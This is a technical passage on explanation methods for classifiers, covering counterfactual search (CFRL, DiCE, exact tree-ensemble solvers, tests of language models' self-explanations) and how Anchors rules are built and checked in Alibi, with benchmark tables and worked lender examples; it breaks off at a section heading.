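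`CounterfactualProto` lacks the limits on features. For a numerical feature, the limits set how far the value may fall and rise, as shares of its range. If ages in the data run from 10 to 60, the pair (0, 0.1) allows an increase of up to five years and no decrease. For a categorical feature, a row of ones and zeros marks the permitted values. The clipping in step 3 enforces the limits even if the actor's proposal breaks them. In one example, a census model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for a 40-year-old high-school graduate who works in sales. With race, sex, marital status and several other features fixed, CFRL produces a counterfactual in which he has a master's degree and a white-collar job, and the prediction changes.

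### Validity, sparsity and speed

Samoilescu and colleagues tested CFRL on five data sets with five types of classifier, using up to 1,000 test cases each. The two strongest alternatives were a lookup of the nearest real example in the target class and the random search in DiCE, a program that samples changed inputs. Each cell gives the share of valid counterfactuals, then the size of the change to numerical features. The breast cancer data have no numerical features.

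| Data set | CFRL | DiCE, random search | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 98.6%, 0.19 | 99.9%, 1.76 | 91.0%, 0.39 |
| Breast cancer | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 86.8%, 0.32 | 92.7%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.46 |
| Bank marketing | 98.3%, 0.15 | 100%, 1.39 | 100%, 0.31 |
| Spam | 99.2%, 0.17 | 99.6%, 0.28 | 100%, 0.30 |

CFRL has no advantage in validity, but it makes much smaller numerical changes. DiCE's random search changed fewer categorical features than CFRL on all four data sets that have them. Samoilescu and colleagues write that CFRL was significantly sparser than the nearest real example on every data set, for both numerical and categorical features. Their figures for categorical features in the bank data don't support this, since CFRL scored 0.23 and the nearest example scored 0.22.

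A third competing method, LORE, did far worse: between 10% and 26% of its counterfactuals were valid. LORE fits a simple set of rules around the case and derives the counterfactual from them. A change that flips the rules' prediction often leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

The published averages combine all five classifiers, only three of which were tree models. They show that CFRL works on a mixture that includes trees, but they don't measure its performance on trees alone.

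Once trained, CFRL produced all the counterfactuals for a test set within a few seconds, while the other methods were allowed up to ten seconds for each one. These times exclude training, during which CFRL sends the model 12.8 million inputs (100,000 steps with 128 candidates each). A bank that wants to explain every refusal by its own model can easily run that many queries, but an outside auditor who pays per query and has fifty cases to examine probably can't afford them and would be better off with random search.

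An invalid output from CFRL shows only that the actor failed on that case. Repeating a request also produces the same answer. Sampling different feature limits adds some variety, but it reduced validity from 86.8% to 76.6% on the forest data. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026) found in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* that class-aware agents produced significantly more valid counterfactuals than class-blind ones, which supports CFRL's practice of giving the actor both the current class and the target class.

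### Several counterfactuals at once

Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan designed DiCE to return a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another. They measure the set's variety by the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its members. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is zero if they are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common. The applicant refused by the three trees could get a loan by raising her income above 0.8, or by raising it above 0.6 and her savings above 0.9. These two counterfactuals locate the boundary in two places, and only the second shows that the lender uses savings.

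DiCE's gradient mode works only on differentiable models, but InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* lists three methods that work on any model: random search, genetic search and a k-d tree lookup of real examples. Random search samples new values for a few features and adds more features if the class doesn't change. This may explain why it changes few categorical features but moves numerical ones so far. Genetic search repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates. In Samoilescu and colleagues' test, only 34% of its counterfactuals on the census data were valid, because its score weighs closeness against the change of class and can rank a close candidate highly even if it doesn't change the class.

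### Proving that a counterfactual is the closest

The flat output that makes gradient search fail is useful to anyone who can read the trees. The model doesn't distinguish between two incomes that fall between the same pair of thresholds, so the thresholds divide all possible inputs into a finite number of boxes. The lender's three trees have two income thresholds and one savings threshold, which makes six boxes, and the lender approves three of them. If distance is the sum of the changes, the refused applicant is 0.3 from the nearest approved box that requires a change in income alone and 0.5 from the one that also requires a change in savings. Checking all six boxes proves that changing income alone is the shortest route.

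Twenty features with fifty thresholds each would make more than 10³⁴ boxes, so a real ensemble needs a solver that can rule out many boxes at once. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions on numbers and yes-or-no choices. The yes-or-no choices record which leaf, or end point, of each tree the counterfactual reaches. The conditions require it to reach exactly one leaf per tree, satisfy every comparison on the path to that leaf, and give the target class the highest total score. Their method, OCEAN, finds the counterfactual closest to the original input within seconds.

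Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, compared OCEAN with their own solver, which works directly with the intervals between thresholds. They used ten data sets and ensembles of 100 trees, with a limit of 15 minutes per case. Both solvers found the closest counterfactual and proved it was the closest in more than 99% of cases. For random forests that average their trees' scores, the new solver's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across data sets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Khouna and colleagues note that methods that don't guarantee the closest counterfactual can return changes more than ten times larger than necessary.

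A proof of this kind also establishes that no input closer than the counterfactual changes the class. An auditor can also fix every feature except savings. If the solver then proves that no counterfactual exists, no change in savings alone can alter the decision for that applicant. A failed search by CFRL or DiCE would not prove this. The result holds for the applicant with an income of 0.5, who can gain at most one vote through savings, but not for someone with an income of 0.7.

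Exact search needs the thresholds and scores inside the trees, so only the company or an auditor who has the model file can use it. The closest counterfactual may also be an unusual input. In Khouna and colleagues' tests, the share of closest counterfactuals that passed an outlier check ranged from 18% to 96% across data sets. Both solvers can require counterfactuals to pass the check, but the search then takes longer.

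### Minimal edits to a text

A text has no thresholds to list and can be edited in unlimited ways, so programs propose edits and test them on the classifier. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of proposing edits. One is to swap keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and query the classifier after each swap. The other is to have a separate language model write candidate versions, which the program tests in the same way.

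The usual measure of size is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define closeness as

1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

One of their examples is an eleven-word review of a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". Changing this to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" takes seven single-word edits, for a closeness of 0.36. Replacing only "dull", "predictable" and "failed" takes three, for a closeness of 0.73. Both changes make the review positive, but the first gives little idea of which words mattered. An even smaller change may work, and since nobody can test every possible text, a text counterfactual gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary.

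### Language models asked about their own decisions

A language model can both classify a text and write the counterfactual. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced a test of whether such counterfactuals match the model's behaviour. The model classifies a paragraph, edits it as little as possible to reverse the sentiment, and then classifies the edited version. If the class hasn't changed, the model's explanation of its own behaviour was wrong.

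The last step, in which the model classifies its own counterfactual, should take place in a fresh conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models with and without the earlier exchange visible. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted incomes from census descriptions, 67% of its counterfactuals were valid in a fresh conversation and 99% with the earlier exchange visible. The higher figure presumably reflects consistency with what the model had just written more than accuracy about the boundary. On school mathematics problems, where the task was to revise a question so that the answer became a given number, fewer than 10% of most models' counterfactuals were valid. A Llama model revised one problem to make the answer 25, but the correct answer to the new version was 22, and the model answered 26.

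Neither of these tests could measure how far a counterfactual was from the closest one. Mayne and colleagues measured this on three small tasks, in which seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could query the models on every input and find the whole decision boundary and the closest counterfactual for each case. They then asked the models for counterfactuals, first without mentioning size and then with an instruction to make the smallest edit that would work. Excess distance is how much further a valid counterfactual lies from the input than the closest one does, on a scale where 1 is the largest distance between any two inputs.

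| | No mention of size | Smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, income task, mean of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly the closest, mean of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance for o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

Without the instruction, the models made changes so large that they were almost certain to change the prediction. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often gave the largest house the task allowed, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That answer is valid, but it would be valid for almost any model of house prices, so it reveals very little about o3. With the instruction, most of the edits were too small to change the prediction. These failed edits are worse for an auditor because each one is a false statement about what the model would do.

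Mayne and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the failures. The first was an unstable decision boundary, but when they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. The second was an inability to compare distances, but the three reasoning models could do this almost perfectly and still failed. In 30 reasoning traces from one of them, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if it were explaining some other system. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

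### Replies and later models

Kalyvas and colleagues' results look much better. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the share of valid counterfactuals rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Across the whole study, the share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The prompts asked for minimal changes. With the basic prompt, the largest Llama model's edits to reviews had a closeness of 0.88.

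This is consistent with the earlier finding. Nobody knows the smallest sufficient edit to a film review, so an edit with a closeness of 0.88 could still change several times more than necessary. Editing reviews is also easier, because anyone can guess that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will change a sentiment label, whereas finding the age at which a particular model's income prediction changes requires knowledge of that model. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to list the decisive words before editing usually made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that human annotators had marked. It did not consistently make the edits more valid, so an explanation can look more sensible without being more accurate.

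Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which has the same first author as the 2025 study. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to explain their decisions in ordinary prose. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the improvement in accuracy with the explanation, as a share of the possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, and their explanations were slightly more useful than those written by models from other families that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria, but it does not show that they can locate a boundary.

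Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. In a counterfactual that only swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, which refutes the explanation.

Training may help models predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to state how their answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. When the models' behaviour changed, their statements changed to match, even though the training answers described the original model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and the predictions also improved on kinds of prompt not in the training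 data.

### Running the edit

Language models also differ from the other classifiers because they can give different answers to the same prompt. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to treating a single run as conclusive evidence about an explanation. With random sampling, an edit changes how often an answer occurs, so one new query may not be enough to tell whether a counterfactual is valid.

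Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating model tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were responsible by replacing them with "a" and "b", and the error then occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The researchers count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 points or less. They point out that anyone with access to the model can test an edit directly instead of asking the model to predict the result. An investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2.

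## How an anchor rule is built

Checking an anchor rule takes many queries because the rule describes the classifier's behavior across a whole region, whereas one query is enough to confirm a counterfactual. There are also many candidate rules to check. The method Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018 builds a rule one predicate at a time and is designed to use few queries on candidates that won't be part of the final anchor.

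### The optimisation problem

Several rules may be precise enough for a given input. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one that applies to the most inputs:

maximise cov(A) subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here cov(A) and prec(A) are the coverage and precision of the rule A, τ is the precision the user requires, and δ is the risk of error the user will accept. Because prec(A) can't be computed exactly for an arbitrary model, the search estimates it from samples, and an unlucky sample can make a poor rule look good. With τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a rule whose true precision is below 0.95 should pass in no more than 5% of runs.

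Checking every possible rule is feasible only when there are few features. If each feature contributes one possible predicate, which a rule either includes or leaves out, m features give 2ᵐ rules. The census income data that come with Alibi have twelve features, so there are 4,096 rules, and an auditor with free queries could check them all. A film review of 100 words gives about 10³⁰ rules, which is too many to check.

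Finding the smallest set of inputs that is enough to keep the output the same would be hard even with full access to the model. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers in the form of logical circuits with yes-or-no inputs. It shows that deciding whether fixing at most k inputs can keep the output the same with at least a given probability, while the other inputs vary at random, is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which the researchers call "beyond the scope of conventional computing". The problem is hard both because there are many subsets to check and because the probability is hard to compute for any one of them. Sampling can estimate the probability well enough, but even then no fast algorithm can always get reasonably close to the smallest sufficient subset unless P = NP, meaning that every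 problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

Numerical features have a similar problem. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) proves that finding a box close to the largest possible one can take about as many queries as there are ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for ten features and about 155 million for thirty. These are worst cases, and a real model may need far fewer queries.

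### Predicates and altered inputs

For tabular data, Alibi divides each numerical feature into bins at chosen percentiles of the reference data, by default the quartiles. A predicate then restricts a numerical feature to a range of bins that includes the input's bin, or a categorical feature to the input's category.

To estimate a rule's precision, Alibi draws random rows from the reference data. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, it then overwrites the features named in the rule with values from other rows that satisfy the rule, and leaves the other features unchanged. If the rule is "never married", a sampled person keeps his age, occupation and hours of work, and only his marital status changes. The unchanged features still come from one real record, but their combination with the new values may not match any real person. If fewer rows satisfy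 the rule than the search requires, Alibi copies values from rows that satisfy part of it and draws the remaining features one at a time. It estimates coverage separately, as the share of 10,000 randomly drawn rows that satisfy the rule.

For images, the explainer divides the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, because single pixels are too numerous and mean nothing to a reader on their own. Each predicate keeps one superpixel unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues covered the other superpixels with parts of a different picture. Alibi can do this too, or it can fill each hidden superpixel with its average colour. Alibi's `p_sample` setting is the share of superpixels that it alters. Seldon recommends tuning the segmentation, since badly drawn patches slow the search and give anchors that are hard to interpret.

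In one of the original examples, the image classifier Inception labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several patches of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at altered images that still got the label with a probability above 90%, including some that put the dog underwater or in the sky, or gave it a human body. They admit that such images are unrealistic, but the images show that Inception can predict "beagle" without the dog's legs or a plausible background. For text, the predicates are words that must stay in place while others change.

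### Adding one predicate at a time

The basic search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step each time and never goes back:

1. Start with the empty rule, which every input satisfies. If the model gives nearly all sampled inputs the same class as x, Alibi stops here and returns the empty rule.
2. Form the candidates by adding each unused predicate to the current rule.
3. Sample from the candidates until one stands out as the most precise, or close to it.
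4. Sample further from that candidate until it is clear whether its precision reaches τ. If it does, return it. If not, make it the current rule and go back to step 2.

For the invented lender, the quartiles of both features are at 0.375, 0.75 and 1.125. The refused applicant has income and savings of 0.5 each, so both values fall in the second bin, between 0.375 and 0.75. Suppose each bin is one predicate and the threshold is 0.90.

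| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.46 | 1 |
| Income in her bin | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Savings in her bin | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Both in her bins | 0.98 | 0.0625 |

The empty rule fails because the lender refuses only 46% of all possible applications. The income bin is the better first predicate, but an applicant in that bin can still get a loan with enough savings. Adding the savings bin leaves a small square in which the lender approves only a triangle in the top right corner, 1.9% of the square's area. The search accepts this rule, which covers one application in sixteen.

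### Choosing between candidates with KL-LUCB

In practice the search has to estimate the precisions in this table, and estimating all of them equally well would waste queries to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is an arm. To pull an arm, the search draws one altered input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the model gives the altered input the same class as x, and 0 otherwise. An arm's long-run average reward is the rule's precision.

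The algorithm they use is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. If n samples have given an average of p, the upper bound is the largest q, and the lower bound the smallest q, for which

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ β.

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities p and q. β grows as δ shrinks and as the number of candidates or rounds increases. These bounds are tight when p is close to 1, as it is for good anchors. For example, if 98 of 100 samples keep the class and β is 2.3 (the value Alibi uses for its final check on a rule when δ = 0.1), the lower bound is 0.93. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that ignores how close p is to 1, would give 0.87.

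In each round, KL-LUCB picks the candidate with the highest average (the leader) and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound (the challenger). It draws more samples for both and updates their bounds. It stops when the challenger's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound. Clearly bad candidates have low upper bounds, so they get few samples. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan found strong evidence that this kind of adaptive sampling is better than "racing", which samples all surviving candidates equally and eliminates some along the way.

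If A* is the most precise candidate in the round, the chosen rule A satisfies

P( prec(A) ≥ prec(A*) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The lender's two bins differ by only 0.06. With Alibi's defaults of δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, KL-LUCB would need roughly 600 samples for each bin before stopping. Lowering ε to 0.01 would raise this to more than 6,000, but the applicant would gain nothing, because both first choices lead to the same pair of bins. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that two nearly equal candidates can need a very large number of samples, and suggest a larger ε or δ, or a cap on sampling. Their own explanations took a few seconds to a few minutes each.

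### Accepting or rejecting a rule

The best candidate in a round may still be too imprecise to be an anchor. In the 2018 paper, the search keeps sampling from it until the lower bound on its precision is above τ, which makes it an anchor, or the upper bound is below τ, which rules it out.

Alibi's test is looser. Its search code accepts a rule as soon as the estimated precision is at least τ and the lower bound is above τ − 0.05. With τ = 0.95 and the default δ, a rule that keeps the class in 190 of 200 samples passes, with a lower bound of 0.91. For a rule that passes, the samples therefore support a precision above 0.90 with 90% confidence, although the user asked for 0.95. The 0.05 margin is the search's `epsilon_stop` setting, but the `explain` method for tables doesn't pass it on, so a user can't tighten it there.

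The margin greatly reduces the number of queries needed when a rule's precision is close to the threshold. Showing that a rule with a true precision of 0.907 is above 0.90 can take about 17,000 samples, while showing that it is above 0.85 takes about 300.

The code also differs from the formula in a second, smaller way. Alibi's final check tests the bounds after every batch and stops once they are good enough, but it uses the β for a single test on a number of samples fixed in advance. Each extra test gives a poor rule another chance to pass by luck, so the real risk of error can be higher than δ. Havasi and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that finds a safe interval for each feature separately and then merges the intervals into a box. They accept a box only if a set number of random samples from it all pass, and they raise that number with each repeated attempt. For 99% precision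 with 99% confidence, they need at least 459 samples with no failures.

### Beam search

A greedy search keeps only one rule at a time, so it can't undo a bad early choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the B most precise candidates from each round (ten in their experiments) and extends all of them in the next. After the search finds an anchor, it keeps looking for one with more coverage. It discards any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor so far, because adding a predicate can never increase a rule's coverage.

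The lender example shows what a wider beam can gain, provided that we use Alibi's actual predicates. Alibi makes a predicate from each cut between bins, not from each bin. The applicant's income gives three predicates: above 0.375, at most 0.75 and at most 1.125. Her savings give the same three. A rule needs two predicates to confine her income to its bin, between 0.375 and 0.75, and the search will usually find a broader rule first.

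| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Income ≤ 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Savings ≤ 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Income ≤ 0.75 and savings ≤ 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.25 |
| Income ≤ 0.75 and savings ≤ 1.125 | 0.907 | 0.375 |

If the estimates are in the right order, the greedy search starts with "income ≤ 0.75", adds "savings ≤ 0.75" because this gives the highest precision, and returns a rule that covers a quarter of all applications, four times the coverage of the pair of bins. The rule in the last row also meets the precision threshold of 0.90 and covers 1.5 times as many applications as the greedy rule. A beam of two keeps both rules and returns the one with higher coverage.

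Alibi's default beam size is 1, so unless the user changes it, the search is greedy and never compares the coverage of two anchors. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) similarly notes that the default implementation for text looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough instead of the one with the most coverage. Calculating coverage can take a lot of computation, and shorter rules tend to have more coverage. The lender's two anchors both have two predicates, though, so length can't be used to choose between them.

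### What the guarantee leaves out

The KL-LUCB guarantee covers only the candidates in a single round, not rules that the search never formed. For example, suppose a model labels a review positive because it contains the words "not bad", although each word alone may make a negative label more likely. A greedy search that begins with the single most precise word could start from a third word and never try the pair without it. A beam of ten is more likely to keep one of the two words, but it isn't certain to.

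The search also cannot rule out an anchor with wider coverage, or determine how much wider that coverage might be. Low coverage may mean that the model's decision depends on many details of the input, or only that the search missed a wider anchor.

The search may also find no anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule which matches x exactly is always a valid anchor, so their search must end. This no longer holds with bins, because the decision boundary can run through the bin that contains x. At a threshold of 0.999, no rule built from the lender's quartile cuts would qualify. Alibi then logs a warning and returns a rule that did not meet the threshold. Seldon's documentation describes this as the failed rule with the highest coverage, but the code picks the one with the highest estimated precision.

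Seldon's *Anchor explanations for income prediction* includes such a case, in which the search is for an anchor for a person whom a random forest classifies as earning above $50,000. The result has seven predicates, including "married", "white", "male" and "age above 37", with a precision of 0.71 and a coverage of 0.05. Seldon attributes this to the reference data, in which about three quarters of the people are low earners. Only the warning and the precision figure distinguish the output from an anchor, so an auditor who runs hundreds of searches needs to filter out the failures.

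Even a correctly accepted anchor is only guaranteed to hold for most of the inputs that satisfy it. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares Anchors and another sampling method with software that proves whether a set of features is sufficient, without exception, for a neural network's prediction. At most 25% of the sampling methods' explanations passed this test. The test is stricter than the one anchors are meant to pass, since a rule with 95% precision fails it, but the result matters to an auditor who reads "if A, then refuse" as a rule without exceptions.

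Two anchors can also contradict each other, as when an input satisfies one anchor for approval and another for refusal. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice because both rules have high precision. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports a rerun of their experiments on the same three data sets with four kinds of model, generating anchors for the whole validation set. Conflicting anchors appeared in all twelve combinations of data set and model. They were least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

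### Alibi's settings and an example

A short search on a table looks like this:

```python
explainer = AnchorTabular(predict_fn, feature_names,
                          categorical_names=category_map)
explainer.fit(reference_data, disc_perc=[25, 50, 75])
result = explainer.explain(case, threshold=0.95, beam_size=10)
print(result.anchor, result.precision, result.coverage)
```

Alibi's names for the settings are easy to confuse with the paper's symbols. Alibi's `tau` is the paper's ε, and its `threshold` is the paper's τ.

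| Symbol in the paper | Alibi setting | Role | Paper's value | Alibi's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | `threshold` | required precision | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| δ | `delta` | accepted risk of error | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| ε | `tau` | tolerance between candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| B | `beam_size` | rules kept per round | 10 | 1 |
| none | `batch_size` | samples drawn per update | 1 | 100 |
| none | `coverage_samples` | rows used to estimate coverage | not given | 10,000 |

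Three of Alibi's defaults (`delta`, `tau` and `beam_size`) are less demanding than the values in the paper, so an auditor who wants results comparable with the published ones has to set the paper's values herself. A larger `batch_size` gives more certain estimates but uses more queries. With `batch_size` at 100, each round of KL-LUCB uses 200. The tabular `explain` method also accepts `stop_on_first`, which should end the search at the first valid anchor, but the code never passes it to the search.

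Seldon's standard example uses the Adult data set of US census records. For a person whose income the model predicts to be $50,000 or less, Alibi returns an anchor with two predicates: the person has never married, and the relationship column contains "Own-child". The anchor has a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.13.

"Own-child" means the census recorded the person as a child of someone in the household. The coverage figure means about 13% of the sampled records have both properties. The precision figure means that when Alibi held both properties fixed and varied everything else, the model predicted a low income every time, or often enough for the figure to round to 1.00.

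A reader should compare this precision with that of the empty rule, which fixes no features. About three quarters of the people in these data are low earners, so if the model predicts roughly the same proportion, the empty rule would have a precision near 0.75. The two predicates account for the rise to 1.00, but the output doesn't show that both are necessary. With the default beam of 1, the search tests only one rule of each length against the threshold, so it has established only that the first predicate it chose was not enough alone, and the other might have been enough.

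### The original simulations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with simulated users on three data sets: incomes from the Adult data set, records of people released from prison, and loans from the website Lending Club. They trained three models on each. They computed an explanation for every case in a validation set and applied it to a separate test set. A simulated user given an anchor predicts only the test cases that satisfy it. Precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's, and coverage is the share of test cases that receive a prediction.

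LIME's linear explanations don't specify which inputs they apply to, so the experimenters simulated two kinds of LIME user. One applies each explanation to every test case. The other applies it only when the linear model's probability is above a cut-off, which the experimenters tuned to match the anchors' precision. All figures are percentages.

| Data set and model | Anchor precision | LIME precision, no cut-off | Anchor coverage | LIME coverage, tuned cut-off |
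|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Incomes, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Incomes, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Reoffending, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
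| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors' precision stayed close to or above the 95% target, even though they were tested on real cases and not on the altered inputs that the search had sampled. LIME without a cut-off was wrong between 19% and 34% of the time.

LIME with a tuned cut-off covered more cases than anchors in five of the nine comparisons, including all three on incomes. The experimenters say no real user could tune the cut-off this way, because it meant looking at the test set, and the right value varied from 67% to 91%. That is a fair reason not to count these five results against anchors. But a single anchor describes little of a model's behavior. For the neural network that predicted reoffending, the average anchor applied to about one test case in ninety. Coverage was highest on the loans, probably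 because a borrower's credit score often determines the prediction by itself. One anchor for the boosted trees was a score of at most 649, which led to the prediction "bad loan".

To cover more cases with a set of anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues picked anchors one at a time, always taking the one that covered the most remaining validation cases. For the boosted trees on the reoffending data, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, but ten anchors picked this way covered about half. Choosing the ten requires first computing an anchor for every validation case, so the amount of computation per search matters more.

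### Faster searches

The running time depends heavily on the model, because most of it goes into querying the model on altered inputs. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) looked for the words that most often act as anchors across a whole collection of documents. The released code took almost two days on 10,000 documents, and their optimised version still took more than an hour. They then skipped words that could no longer reach the top of the list, considered 50 replacements for each hidden word instead of 500, and lowered the precision threshold for words that had often been anchors before. Together these steps made the computation up to 30 times faster with little loss in the quality of the list. The lower threshold is acceptable for ranking words, but it would weaken the precision claim for any single anchor.

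*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) speeds up individual explanations by reusing rules from earlier ones. While explaining an input, the program stores an unfinished rule with a precision of around 0.8. When a new input arrives, the program looks for a similar one in its memory. If it finds one, it replaces each predicate in the stored rule with the most similar feature of the new input, so a rule about the word "best" in one review can become a rule about "nice" in another. It then continues the ordinary search from this rule instead of the empty one, and the final rule must still reach the full precision threshold.

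| Model and task | Anchors, mean time (s) | MAnchors, mean time (s) | Speed-up | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, incomes | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Neural network, incomes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Boosted trees, incomes | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| Random forest, film reviews | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
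| YOLOv8, photographs | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

MAnchors saves the most time where explanations take longest. For a language model with eight billion parameters, it cut the time per explanation from more than eight minutes with the original method to about one minute. For the boosted trees, it saves less than a tenth of a second. On two further tasks with a smaller language model, Gemma 2 2B, the speed-ups were 4.56× and 2.91×.

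The drawback is that the rules become somewhat longer and narrower. For Llama, the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. On one of the Gemma tasks, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Precision hardly changed for Llama, as expected, since both methods add predicates until they reach the same threshold.

In the experiments, the memory starts empty, and the program needed up to 100 inputs per category to fill it, so an auditor with fifty cases to examine would see much less benefit. Yu and colleagues report running both methods with δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default. By their definition, this requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold, whereas the original paper used δ = 0.05. A smaller δ would make both methods slower and might change the ratio between their running times.

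Another way to save queries is to search a simpler model. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that fits a decision tree to the classifier and reads rules off the tree. Over 100 test cases, the tool was 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, although the rules from Anchors were shorter on average. It sometimes returned no rule because the tree was not confident enough about the case. Its rules also describe the classifier only to the extent that the tree matches it, whereas Anchors tests every rule on the classifier itself.

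## How far an anchor's stated precision can be trusted

Alibi estimates an anchor's precision on altered inputs that it builds from the reference data, so the estimate depends on both the model and the data. When savings range from 0 to 1.5, the lender refuses 61% of applicants with an income between 0.375 and 0.75. If an auditor takes her reference data from a branch where nobody has savings above 0.75, the rule that predicts refusal for this income range has a precision of 0.99, even though the lender's formula is the same. This is because applicants in this range need savings of at least 0.667 to get a loan, and few of the branch's customers have that much. Anyone who relied on the 0.99 at a branch with the full range of savings would wrongly predict refusal for about two in five applicants in this income range.

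Drawing more samples would not correct this. The confidence bounds in the search account only for the error from having too few samples, so a larger sample would only tighten the bounds around 0.99. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that finding a realistic perturbation distribution is still difficult in some domains. Switching to LIME would not avoid the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that LIME's perturbation distribution is closely related to the one for anchors.

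### Imbalanced reference data

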